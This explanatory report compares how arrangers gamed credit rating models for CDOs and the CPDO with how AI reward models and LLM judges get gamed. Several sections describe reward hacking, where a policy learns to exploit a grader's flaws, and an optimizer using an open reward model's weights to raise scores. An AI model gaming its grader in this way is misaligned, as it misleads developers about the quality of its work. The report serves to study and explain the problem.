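# What the gaming of credit rating models teaches about AI judges and reward models

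## How bonds are rated and how AI answers are graded

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. The three largest are Standard and Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. Their grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to D, with plus and minus signs for finer steps (Moody's uses slightly different symbols). Debt rated BBB- or above counts as investment grade, and traders call anything lower speculative, or junk. For most of their history the agencies mainly graded single borrowers, and a company cannot easily rebuild itself to suit a rating formula. A bank that assembles a bond out of other bonds can more easily do so, by swapping the underlying bonds and adjusting the terms until the new bond gets the grade the bank wants. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the reverse-engineering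 of rating models by some issuers as one possible cause of the inflated ratings that preceded the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

Developers of AI language models now depend on automatic grades too. They use software to score a model's answers and train the model to score higher. Here, a "grader" is anything that turns a piece of work into a score, from a rating agency's model to a script that tests computer code. "Gaming" a grader means raising the score without a matching improvement in the quality the score is supposed to measure.

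### Making a AAA bond out of junk

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of bonds or loans whose losses fall on different layers of investors in a fixed order. Each layer is called a tranche. The arranger is the bank that chooses the assets, designs the tranches, seeks the ratings and sells the deal.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three bonds each promise $1, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The arranger pools the bonds and sells three $1 tranches. The junior tranche bears the first dollar of loss, the middle tranche the second and the senior tranche the third. The article also reprints Fitch's estimates of how often bonds of each grade default within ten years. If the 10 percent is a ten-year figure, those estimates put each original bond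 at about BB+, the top of the junk range, and the tranches come out as follows.

| Tranche | Loses its $1 when | Probability | Grade on Fitch's ten-year figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | all three bonds default | 0.1% | AAA |
| Middle | at least two default | 2.8% | BBB+ |
| Junior | at least one defaults | 27.1% | B |

Two thirds of a pool of junk bonds is now investment grade, including the third rated AAA. The arranger has changed who bears the losses but not the total expected loss. The three probabilities add up to an expected loss of 30 cents, the same as for the original three bonds at 10 cents each.

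A tranche's subordination is the amount of loss that lower tranches absorb before that tranche loses anything. The senior tranche above has $2 of subordination in a $3 deal, but larger pools need much less. Coval and colleagues also simulated a pool of 100 bonds, each just below investment grade, and found that 12 percent subordination was enough for the remaining 88 percent of the deal to be rated AAA. Investors pay more for safer tranches, so an arranger wants the senior tranche to be as large as possible, with only enough subordination to earn the grade. Fitch counted roughly 60 percent of the world's structured products as AAA in 2007, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

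The weak point is the assumption that the bonds default independently. Suppose that one time in a hundred the three bonds are tied together, so that all survive or all default, and that otherwise they remain independent. Each bond still defaults 10 percent of the time, so its individual record looks the same. But the senior tranche now fails about 0.2 percent of the time, twice as often as before, narrowly missing AAA, for which Fitch's figure is 0.19 percent. If the bonds are tied together one time in five, the tranche fails about 2.1 percent of the time and belongs at A-. If they are always tied together, every tranche is as risky as the bonds. An analyst who grades one company's bond never has to estimate this correlation, but it determines a CDO's grade, and the analyst has to get it from a model.

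Arrangers then repeated the process, pooling the lower tranches of many deals and cutting the pool into new tranches. The resulting CDO-squared magnifies mistakes. In the simulation by Coval and colleagues, raising the bonds' five-year default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent left the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO at AAA but dropped a AAA tranche of the CDO-squared into the BBB range. According to Moody's figures they cite, the share of CDOs built on other structured products rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

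At least formally, the model alone did not determine the rating. *CDO rating methodology* (Fender and Kiff, 2004) describes a process in which a model estimates the losses on the pool, analysts then work through the cash flows and legal terms, and a committee decides the rating. All three agencies maintained that a final rating could differ from the model's result.

The agencies also mean different things by a grade. Standard and Poor's and Fitch rate on the probability of default, the chance that a tranche suffers any loss. Moody's rates on expected loss, which multiplies that chance by the share of the money that investors lose when it happens. For example, a thin tranche of $1 million and a thick one of $80 million might each have a 1 percent probability of default. If a default wipes out the thin tranche but only a tenth of the thick one, the expected loss is 1 percent on the thin tranche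 and 0.1 percent on the thick one. Fender and Kiff found in their own worked deals that expected loss favors thick senior tranches, while probability of default favors thin ones lower down. An arranger who knows which measure an agency uses can size the tranches to suit it.

### Who pays for a rating and who needs one

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, according to the Mercatus Center (2009), a research centre at George Mason University. Today the issuer of the debt usually pays. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC (2025), describe "issuer-pay" as the agencies' main business model and explain that it creates a conflict of interest, because an agency may rate debt higher than it deserves to keep the client.

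Before the crisis, people disagreed about how much this mattered. In 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that the conflict was no worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds, because an agency depends on its reputation. Coval and colleagues quote that conclusion as an example of the market's view at the time. The reputation argument holds only if investors discover bad ratings reasonably soon, but a rating that concerns the next ten years can be wrong for a long time before anyone can prove it. In 2006 Moody's earned more from structured products (44 percent of its revenue) than from corporate bonds (32 percent).

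Investors bought highly rated debt partly because they believed the ratings, but often because regulations required it. In 1936 the US bank regulator barred banks from holding bonds that the agencies' manuals rated below investment grade, and the regulators of insurers and later of pension funds followed. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to decide how much capital (roughly, the owners' money available to absorb losses) securities dealers must hold. International banking rules later let a bank hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. A bank that considered two bonds equally good therefore had reason to prefer the one rated AAA, and an arranger could profit from that rating whether or not it was accurate.

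Congress tried to reduce this reliance on ratings in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Most have reportedly done so, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the Federal Reserve resumed requiring investment-grade ratings for some of its emergency lending in 2020. Private demand for ratings is harder to reduce by law. Investment contracts commonly name the agencies whose ratings a fund manager must use, and some bond indices include only securities that particular agencies have rated, as SEC staff note. Insurers also still hold less capital against better-rated assets.

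### Reward models, judges and rubrics

There is no formula for the quality of most text a language model produces, so developers build graders. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers have been building the same tool under several names, since each version takes generated text and returns a score for its quality.

A reward model is a model that developers train for this purpose on human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. In the usual set-up, due to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each answer a number, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

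1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The score is an estimate of what raters would choose. It is close to quality only to the extent that the raters could recognize quality and the training examples resemble the answers scored later.

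An LLM (large language model) judge is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to grade an answer, without special training for the task. The prompt often includes a correct answer for reference. It may also contain a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect. Where a task allows it, developers use a simpler grader that runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution.

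Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the policy produces mostly the sort of answer that scored well, for whatever reason.

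When a model scores well because of a flaw in the grader, researchers call it reward hacking. Gehrmann traces the problem to systems that predate today's chatbots. Researchers trained translation and summarization models to maximize word overlap with a human text, and the models produced the right words but not fluent sentences. Graders that compared meaning instead of words reduced the problem considerably. Much larger models have since also hacked reward models and LLM judges.

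### Why selecting on a score also selects its errors

This can happen even when no one intends to cheat. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the grader's error, and the two are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of that score, or about 1.77.

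Selection still helps, because a random answer has an expected quality of 0. A perfect grader would have picked an answer of quality 2.51. With a worse grader, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning score rises to about 5.61 while the winner's quality falls to 1.12. Someone who saw only the scores would think the worse grader had found the better answer. The same arithmetic applies to an arranger who runs 100 versions of a CDO through a rating model and sells the one with the best rating.

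Random error does less harm than a consistent fault, because nobody can learn to produce it. Suppose the original grader also gives 10 extra points, regardless of quality, to any answer with a certain feature, perhaps a confident opening phrase, and one answer in fifty has it. Among 100 answers, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one has the feature, and an answer with it then almost always wins. The winner's average quality drops from 1.77 to about 0.56. Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it makes the feature more common in the next batch.

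Errors in real AI graders seem to be at least partly repeatable. Gehrmann had language models judge whether 7,793 summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89 percent of the time, while human raters in the original data had agreed 73 percent of the time. Yet the judges matched the human verdicts only about 70 to 74 percent of the time. He infers that the two models respond to similar features of the text, but says quirks in the human labels may explain some of the gap.

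The score alone can't show how much of it reflects quality and how much is error. Finding out requires a gold check, a more trustworthy measure that isn't used in selection or training, such as careful review by experts. For bonds, the gold check is whether they default, which is known only years after the sale.

### Four kinds of access to a grader

How much someone can inflate a score depends on what they can do with the grader, so this report compares the finance and AI cases on that basis.

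Owning a copy of the grader gives the most freedom to game it, because the owner can test any number of candidates in private and can often read the formula and work backwards from it. Arrangers had copies once the agencies published their rating tools, and anyone who downloads an open reward model has one too. Someone with unlimited queries can search nearly as much but can't see how the grader works. A policy in training is in this position, except that the developer can record every attempt and replace the grader halfway through.

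Some parties can have only a few submissions graded, such as a company entering a model in a public ranking that limits entries. In the example with bell-curve errors, error adds about 1.09 points to the score of the top-scoring candidate out of 10, compared with 1.77 points out of 100 candidates and 2.72 out of 10,000. Limiting submissions therefore helps, but less than one might expect, and a contestant can partly get around the limit by practising privately on a similar grader.

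An issuer can also get a better rating through its influence over the agency. It doesn't need to understand the rating model if the agency will relax the model to keep the issuer's fees. Before 2008, an arranger could have both this influence and a copy of the model, so it is hard to tell from an inflated rating alone which one caused it. An AI model in training has no fees to withhold, but the company training it usually chooses the grader and has its own reasons to welcome a high score.

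## CDO rating models that banks could run themselves

In the early 2000s, an investment bank planning a CDO could run a rating agency's own model to see how the agency would grade the deal. The agencies had made their models freely available, and arrangers used them to design deals before asking for a rating, according to *The role of ratings in structured finance* (2005), a report by a working group of central bankers for the Committee on the Global Financial System.

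The models estimated losses on the pool, which was the first stage of a rating. They all used a probability of default for each asset, an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and an assumption about how strongly defaults were correlated. The agencies differed most on the correlation assumption.

### Moody's diversity score

Moody's binomial method, introduced in 1996, replaces a pool of bonds with a smaller imaginary pool in which every bond is the same size and defaults independently. The number of bonds in the imaginary pool is called the diversity score. Real pools are harder to analyze because their bonds differ in size and their defaults are correlated.

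Fender and Kiff describe Moody's method, which sorted borrowers into 33 industries. A borrower whose debt was at least the average size for the pool counted as 1, and a smaller one counted as a fraction. Moody's then added up the counts within each industry and converted each total using a table that gave additional borrowers less credit than the first.

| Average-sized borrowers in one industry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
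|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the diversity score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

As a formula,

DS = Σ G( Σ min{1, Fᵢ / F̄} )

where Fᵢ is the amount borrower i owes, F̄ is the average amount and G is the conversion in the table. The inner sum runs over the borrowers in one industry and the outer sum over the industries.

Fender and Kiff's example pool has 60 bonds of $10 million each, six from each of ten industries. All have a grade of BB- and a 2.81 percent chance of default. Each industry contributes 3.0, so the diversity score is 30, and the imaginary pool has 30 independent bonds of $20 million. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly j of them default:

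P(j) = 30! / (j! (30 − j)!) × 0.0281^j × 0.9719^(30 − j)

Suppose a default costs investors 55 percent of what the bond owes, or $11 million per imaginary bond, and the senior tranche has $25 million of subordination. Two defaults cost $22 million, so the senior tranche loses nothing. A third brings total losses to $33 million, and the senior tranche loses $8 million.

| Imaginary bonds that default | Probability | Loss to the senior tranche |
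|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 94.9% | none |
| 3 | 4.17% | $8 million |
| 4 | 0.81% | $19 million |
| 5 | 0.12% | $30 million |
| 6 or more | 0.02% | $41 million or more |

Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives about $0.53 million. That is 0.093 percent of the $575 million tranche, matching the figure Fender and Kiff report.

The imaginary pool tends to understate the chance of many defaults at once, so Moody's raised the default probability to compensate. For a tranche that was meant to be AAA, it raised the probability by half. In the example, that changes the default probability from 2.81 to 4.22 percent and brings the expected loss to about 0.27 percent.

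Now suppose that the 60 bonds come from 20 industries instead of ten, three from each. The diversity score rises to 40, and the expected loss (before Moody's adjustment) drops from 0.093 to 0.044 percent, although no single bond has become less likely to default. The pool is safer if the 20 industries really do well or badly independently of each other, but the formula gives the same result if the arranger has only found bonds with more varied labels and the pool is no safer.

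### Tools that simulate defaults

Standard and Poor's released CDO Evaluator in 2001. By late 2004, Fitch had a similar tool called VECTOR, and Moody's had one called CDOROM. Moody's used CDOROM for CDOs with a fixed pool of credit derivatives and kept the binomial method for most others. All three tools use Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random outcomes and counts how often each one occurs.

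The simulation treats a borrower as defaulting when its assets become worth less than its debts. The tool sets each borrower's threshold for asset value so that the borrower defaults as often as its rating implies. In each run, it draws correlated random changes in the borrowers' asset values, checks which borrowers fall below their thresholds, and adds up the losses. After enough runs, the results approximate the full range of possible losses on the pool. Standard and Poor's found half a million runs sufficient for most pools, according to GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator*, an account by the agency's head of quantitative analytics in London. His team estimated the default probabilities from the rating histories of 9,740 companies between 1981 and 2003, of which 1,386 had defaulted.

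Asset values are hard to observe, so the agencies had to estimate their correlation indirectly.

| Tool | Method | Source of the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's binomial method | Imaginary pool of independent bonds | Implied by the industry table |
| Standard and Poor's CDO Evaluator | Simulation of a single period | Past defaults |
| Fitch's VECTOR | Simulation of several periods | Share prices, by industry and region |
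| Moody's CDOROM | Simulation that also varies recoveries | Share prices |

A correlation between asset values produces a much smaller correlation between defaults. For two BB- bonds like those in the example, an asset correlation of 30 percent produces a default correlation of only 7.56 percent.

### The arranger's loop

Arrangers most wanted to know how much subordination a tranche needed for its target grade, and CDO Evaluator reported this directly. If the target grade allowed a 0.5 percent chance of loss, the tool found the pool loss that only 0.5 percent of the simulated outcomes exceeded, and the tranche needed at least that much subordination. The tool also compared the deal's actual subordination with the required amount to show the shortfall or surplus.

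If the senior tranche fell short, the arranger could shrink it or swap some of the bonds for others that were higher-rated or from different industries. If there was a surplus, the arranger could enlarge the tranche or buy cheaper bonds. It would then run the tool again. The best deal for the arranger was usually one that barely passed.

Fender and Kiff's pool shows how exact this could be. In one version, they treat all 60 bonds as independent, so each default costs $5.5 million. A rating based on the probability of default then depends only on how many defaults it takes to reach the senior tranche.

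| Subordination | Defaults needed to reach the senior tranche | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $49 million | 9 | 0.0044% |
| $54 million | 10 | 0.00064% |
| $55 million | 11 | 0.000083% |
| $60 million | 11 | 0.000083% |

Fender and Kiff rate the tranche with $55 million of subordination AAA. Ten defaults cost exactly $55 million, so raising subordination from $54 million to $55 million cuts the tranche's probability of loss almost eightfold. Adding another $5 million doesn't change that probability. An arranger who could run the rating model would therefore stop at $55 million, while one without it might have chosen $60 million to be safe.

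For a CDO that owns bonds and passes on their payments, a simulation could take hours to find the subordination needed for a AAA tranche, and Fender and Kiff mention that arrangers tended to keep changing the structure while the agency was rating it. Having to repeat such slow simulations was one reason to keep the cruder binomial method.

Once the design passed, the arranger took it to the agencies, whose analysts might ask for further changes. The central bankers' working group thought that publishing the models had made the market more transparent and might have made ratings more objective. But publishing them also meant that many deals were tuned to the same few formulas. Benmelech and Dlugosz argue in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that any mistake in a rating model compounded over the many CDOs that issuers structured with it. The models did not fully determine the ratings, however.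 Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* and found that the direct output of an agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the deals received.

### Seven grades from one assumption

A deal that only just passes leaves little room for error in the model's assumptions, especially the one about correlation. Fender and Kiff modeled their pool with $50 million of subordination and a 30 percent correlation between the asset values of borrowers in the same industry. With no correlation between industries, the senior tranche had an expected loss of less than 0.001 percent, which put it at AAA. When they raised the correlation between industries to 20 percent and kept the same bonds and default probabilities, the expected loss rose to 0.068 percent and the tranche dropped seven grades to BBB+.

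Both assumptions were close to ones in use. Standard and Poor's assumed no correlation between corporate borrowers in different industries. Fender and Kiff roughly estimated that Fitch had been assuming 20 percent, though its latest figures may have been a little lower. With $25 million of subordination, the expected loss was 0.053 percent under the Standard and Poor's assumptions and 0.288 percent under the Fitch ones. The simulation was simplified and left out the agencies' other adjustments, so the two agencies would not necessarily have graded a real deal so differently.

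Standard and Poor's later assumed correlations of 5 percent between industries and 15 percent within them. Moody's now averages over low, medium and high correlations, with weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent.

An arranger could choose the bonds in a pool, though it could not change the agency's correlations. If a model treats industries as unrelated, a pool of homebuilders, mortgage lenders and furniture makers gets full credit for spanning three of them, even though a fall in house prices would hurt all three. The arranger can find such a pool by trying many and keeping one that scores well for its price, without understanding why it does well.

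### Cutting tranches to suit the agency

Because Moody's rated on expected loss and the other two agencies on the probability of default, the same tranche could earn different grades even when everyone agreed on the losses in the pool. In the version of Fender and Kiff's pool with independent bonds, a $561 million senior tranche with $39 million of subordination has a 0.027 percent chance of losing something, which earns it an A based on the probability of default. Any loss would probably be small, since the eighth default, the first to reach the tranche, costs it only $5 million. Its expected loss is 0.0003 percent, which earns it a AAA on that basis. A AAA based on the probability of default takes $55 million of subordination, as the table above shows, so the arranger can sell $16 million more of the same pool as AAA by choosing the expected-loss rating.

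Thin tranches, by contrast, get a better rating from default probability than from expected loss. Fender and Kiff cut the $39 million beneath the senior tranche into ten pieces, several of them only $1 million thick. The seventh default wipes out four of these, so each of the four has both a default probability and an expected loss of 0.145 percent. That default probability earns a BBB+, but the same expected loss earns only a BBB, because the expected-loss scale assumes that a bond loses 55 percent of its value in a default, whereas these tranches lose everything. An arranger would do best by having the senior tranche rated on expected loss and most of the others on default probability. Fender and Kiff found little evidence that arrangers did this often, partly because many investors wanted both types of rating.

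In *A Theory of Credit Rating Criteria*, Guo, Kou and colleagues examine more generally which rating basis rewards an issuer for splitting its debt. Suppose $100 million of debt has a 1 percent chance of default, and a default always loses half the money. The issuer splits the debt into a junior and a senior tranche of $50 million each. If grades are based on the probability of default, the junior tranche keeps the original grade because its chance of default is still 1 percent, while the senior tranche gets the top grade because it can't lose anything. Investors who pay according to the grade now pay more for the same debt. If grades are based on expected loss, the debt starts at 0.5 percent. The senior tranche improves to zero, but the junior tranche worsens to 1 percent and may lose its grade.

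They prove that this holds well beyond the simple case, provided that investors set prices by grade alone. When ratings depend only on the probability of default, dividing a deal further never lowers its total price, and raises it whenever the division creates a tranche with a new grade. The issuer's best design therefore has as many different grades as possible. A deal's highest possible price is greater under the default-probability basis than under expected loss if the deal can have at least three grades, and the same under both if it can have only two.

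The theorem comparing the two rating bases assumes that both give the senior tranche the same grade wherever the issuer cuts it. That assumption fails for Fender and Kiff's $561 million tranche, which is rated AAA on one basis and A on the other. The theorem therefore does not establish which agency an arranger should have preferred for a real deal, and for the senior tranche the worked numbers favor Moody's.

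Expected loss ratings can be gamed too. Each letter grade covers a range of expected losses, and an arranger can aim for the highest expected loss that still earns the grade. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can still profit from restructuring under expected loss, although their own data and earlier work suggest the gains are much smaller. They also consider more careful investors, who use the ratings to infer the risk of the whole pool. An issuer that knows its pool is bad may then prefer fewer tranches, because each additional rating gives investors more information about the pool.

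### Buying the cheapest bond in each grade

Most of the moves so far exploit how a model combines its inputs, but arrangers could also exploit the inputs themselves. When the pool consisted of bonds that already had ratings, the agencies evaluated each bond by its rating alone. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) gives the example of an issuer choosing between two AA mortgage bonds, one selling at face value and a riskier one selling at 95 percent of face value. Both have the same effect on the CDO's rating, so the issuer has reason to buy the cheaper one. For a pool with a face value of $500 million, that would save $25 million. The market price contained information about risk, but the model did not use price as an input.

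The general argument was circulating by the time of the crisis. Marginal Revolution's *How did the credit rating agencies misfire?* (2008) presents the view that once the agencies settle on their formulas, market participants will find assets that those formulas overvalue. It adds that this view is hard to test.

Some former bankers have said that they did this on purpose. Naked Capitalism's *Were the ratings agencies duped rather than dumb* (2010) quotes a New York Times report on an investigation by Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general. Former Goldman Sachs employees told the newspaper that the bank called the practice "ratings arbitrage" and that the idea was to put the worst possible bonds into a deal for a given rating. In April 2010, the New York Times had reported two other moves: relabelling the companies that service the loans and adding some commercial property loans to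 a pool. Either could make a pool look more varied, which was valuable because, in Moody's table, a bond from a new industry adds 1 to the diversity score, while the sixth bond from one industry adds 0.3.

These press accounts are allegations about what particular people did, and they can't establish how much the moves affected ratings. There is better evidence about the choice of bonds within a grade. In 2008 the hedge fund Pershing Square posted online the contents of CDOs insured by Ambac and MBIA. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer matched the bonds in 528 of these CDOs with a database of about 86,000 mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities. They counted how many notches Standard and Poor's downgraded each bond between July 2007 and July 2009. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA-.

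The ratings of bonds outside CDOs fell by 3.0 notches on average. Among bonds that started with the same grade, those in ordinary CDOs fell at least three notches further. Those in synthetic CDOs, which use derivatives to bet on bonds without owning them, fell about 4.1 notches further, and bonds in both kinds fell 4.6 notches further. Bonds that arrangers used in two or more CDOs also did worse than those they used only once.

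Part of the difference came from characteristics an outsider could have seen. CDOs held a lot of recent home-loan bonds, which did badly everywhere, and their bonds had paid higher interest from the start. After allowing for these and many others, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that bonds in CDOs were still downgraded 50 to 90 percent more severely than comparable bonds. The gap was much smaller, though still statistically significant, among bonds issued in the first half of 2007. Among bonds initially rated BB or below, it disappeared once they included the full set of controls.

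This is good evidence that CDOs collected the most overrated bonds, but weaker evidence that arrangers knew which bonds would fail. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer had the interest rate at which each bond was first sold, but not its price when it went into the CDO. An arranger that simply bought whatever had become cheapest in each grade could have produced at least some of the remaining gap. The banks also did not act as if they knew. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, point out that banks that built CDOs and owned mortgage lenders lost heavily on AAA tranches of their own deals. Searching for cheap bonds with good ratings was enough to concentrate the rating errors in CDOs, as in the earlier example where choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers also selected for the grader's mistakes.

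### What the grade left out

Even an accurate estimate of a tranche's losses would have left out when they arrive, which matters to investors. Two bonds might each have a 1 percent chance of default, but one defaults if a company's new product fails, and the other only in a severe recession. The second is worth less because its losses come when the investor's other holdings are also falling and jobs are scarce. A rating based on the probability of default gives both bonds the same grade, and so does one based on expected loss if both would lose the same amount in default.

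Pooling and tranching turn bonds of the first kind into something like the second. In a large pool, the failure of one company's product hardly matters, and the senior tranche loses money only when many borrowers default together, which mostly happens when the whole economy is in trouble. Coval, Jurek and Stafford made this argument in a second 2009 article, *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*. According to Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's summary of the debate, Coval and his coauthors found that such tranches paid investors far less than other investments with similar risks, and suggested that buyers had looked at expected payoffs, as measured by ratings, and ignored the state of the economy in which defaults would occur.

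Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang replied in 2010 that a pricing model fitted to more of the available market data reproduces the prices of the tranches quite well. If they are right, investors in those tranches were not underpaid. But the dispute is about market prices, and the two bonds in the example get the same grade either way. Anyone who bought by grade alone would have taken on the recession risk without being paid for it.

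Investors could in principle have checked the deals themselves. Hardie and MacKenzie interviewed 90 people who had worked in or regulated these markets, and many of them considered a program called Intex essential. A buyer could choose a default rate for the underlying mortgages, and Intex would calculate the payments to each tranche. But a typical CDO in Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's data held more than a hundred securities, each tied to thousands of mortgages or other debts, and some of those securities were themselves tranches of CDOs. The safest tranches also paid very little. Deutsche Bank reported earning €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion supporting investments of this kind, a return of about 0.1 percent.

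Hardie and MacKenzie conclude that a proper analysis would have cost more than the tranches earned. Each new round of repackaging made the analysis harder without adding money to the pool to pay for it. A more trustworthy check than the rating was therefore available before the defaults, but few buyers could have afforded to use it on every deal. The arrangers had the strongest financial reason to study the rating models closely.

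### An optimizer with its own copy of the judge

Anyone with a copy of an AI grader can run the same loop with text instead of bonds. They generate an answer, score it, change a few sentences and keep the changes that raise the score. If the grader is an open reward model, they can also use its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate which small changes would raise the score fastest. An arranger could similarly use the diversity table to see which bond would add the most.

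The CDO case has fairly close parallels in AI judges and reward models. A rubric that gives a point for mentioning a side effect may do so whether or not the answer explains it properly, much as a new industry label earned diversity credit whether or not the industry was really independent. An optimizer may also find text that is easy to produce relative to its score, as arrangers looked for bonds that were cheap for their grade.

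The search is much easier with text. An arranger had to buy real bonds or find someone to take the other side of a derivative, and then persuade a rating committee and a group of investors. A program can write and score thousands of answers without any of that, so it can find much rarer flaws in the grader. A language model trained on the scores can also learn to exploit these flaws on questions the grader has never scored, whereas an arranger who had tuned one CDO had to start again with the next pool.

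## The constant proportion debt obligation and its AAA rating

Arrangers of ordinary CDOs tuned their deals to models that the rating agencies had published. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which the agencies had no model for, and pressed Standard and Poor's to rate it using the bank's own assumptions. The agency rated it AAA. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought the notes, lost more than 90 percent of their money within two years and sued. Justice Jagot (2012) ruled for the councils in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, after a trial in the Federal Court of Australia that examined the rating step by step.

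### A bet that grows after losses

A CPDO earns money by selling insurance against company defaults through contracts called credit default swaps. The seller collects a regular premium, known as the spread, and pays out if the company defaults. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $1 million at 36 basis points earns $3,600 a year. ABN Amro's product sold insurance on two indices of investment-grade companies, one North American and one European, a combination traders called the Globoxx.

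The investors' money sat in a cash account as collateral, while the CPDO sold insurance on up to 15 times that amount. At a premium of 36 basis points, this brought in 5.4 percent of the investors' principal each year, on top of the interest on the cash. ABN Amro could therefore offer 2 percentage points more than LIBOR, a benchmark rate for lending between banks, when other AAA corporate debt paid close to LIBOR. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) notes that the first deal won several industry awards.

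Leverage also magnified losses. When spreads rise, insurance sold earlier at a lower premium loses value for the seller. A rise of 10 basis points costs the seller of a five-year contract a little under 0.5 percent of the amount insured, or about 7 percent of the principal at 15 times leverage. Investors could lose most of their money this way without any company defaulting.

The manager of the notes reset the leverage using a formula, which Gordy and Willemann give in its typical form:

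leverage = multiplier × (present value of future payments − current value of the assets) / (index spread × remaining years)

The difference in the numerator is the shortfall, which is how much less the assets are worth than what the notes still have to pay. When the assets lost value, the shortfall grew and the manager sold more insurance, up to the limit of 15 times. ABN Amro compared this to doubling your bet after each loss, which usually lets you "bet yourself out of the hole". If the shortfall reached zero, the manager closed the position and paid investors from cash for the rest of the ten years. If the assets fell to 10 percent of the principal, the notes "cashed out" and investors lost the rest.

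The strategy had some logic, because spreads had historically been well above what sellers needed to cover actual defaults, and after a rise they tended to drift back towards an average, a pattern called mean reversion. A seller who raises the stake after a rise will profit if spreads come back down, but the strategy was dangerous if the rise lasted.

### 728 failures in 100,000

A CPDO has no tranches, so an agency cannot rate it by measuring subordination. Standard and Poor's had to simulate how spreads might move over ten years and count the runs in which the notes failed to pay in full. The notes could earn AAA only if they failed in less than 0.728 percent of runs, or fewer than 728 of the usual 100,000.

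ABN Amro knew this pass mark and had a good idea of how the agency would build the simulation. Standard and Poor's had rated other products for the bank, and the bank had hired two of the agency's former employees. Euromoney's *Australian CPDO court ruling unlikely to inflict wider damage on rating industry* names them as Juan-Carlos Martorell and Michael Drexler, the executives mainly responsible for dealing with the agency over the rating. The bank ran its own simulations, without needing a copy of the grader, and worked out a set of inputs that passed. Standard and Poor's, which had not finished a model of its own, adapted one that ABN Amro had developed for an earlier product.

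Gordy and Willemann describe how the agency modeled spreads in the version it published in 2007:

d log(S) = κ(θ − log(S)) dt + σ dW

S is the spread, and θ is the long-run level it drifts towards, on a log scale. κ is the speed of mean reversion, σ is the volatility and dW is a random shock. With κ at 0.4, the spread closes about a third of the gap to θ each year. The inputs in dispute in 2006 were parameters like these.

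| Input | ABN Amro's proposal | Other evidence at the time | Used for the first AAA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting spread | 36 basis points | About the same | 36 basis points |
| Long-run spread | 100 basis points | Average of little more than 50 since the index began; 72 on the agency's own estimate | 40 for one year, then 80 for nine |
| Volatility | 25% | 28% since the index began; 35% in the agency's model of a related product | 15% |
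| Speed of mean reversion | 40% | Neither optimistic nor cautious, in the judge's view | 40% |
| Roll-down benefit | 7% | Defensible but not cautious | 7% |

The roll-down benefit came from renewing the contracts every six months, when the manager closed the old ones and sold new ones with a longer term. Insurance for a shorter period usually costs less, so the manager could usually buy out the old contracts at a profit. Without this assumed benefit, the notes would not have earned even the lowest investment-grade rating.

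### The bank's figure for volatility

Standard and Poor's began with a volatility of 35 percent, but with ABN Amro's other inputs the notes could not reach AAA at that volatility. Nor could they reach it with the agency's long-run spread of 72 basis points. To change the agency's mind, ABN Amro asserted in five written communications that the index's actual average volatility had been 15 percent, when it had been 28 or 29 percent. Jagot could not establish how the bank had arrived at the 15 percent figure. She found that the agency could easily have calculated the volatility and that a reasonably competent agency would have done so.

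Ignoring mean reversion, a spread that starts at 36 basis points with 15 percent volatility will be between about 31 and 42 a year later in two thirds of cases. With 28 percent volatility, the range is about 27 to 48, nearly twice as wide.

The agency's rating committee adopted the false volatility figure of 15 percent while trying to be more careful. It thought a long-run spread of 100 basis points was too high, since actual spreads were around 40 or lower, and it wanted to allow for spreads staying low. It believed that low spreads had coincided with 15 percent volatility, so it used both. The bank had proposed 25 percent for the simulation, but the agency used the more favorable 15 percent because it trusted the bank's account of past volatility. Jagot concluded that without this error the agency could not have rated the notes AAA on any rational basis.

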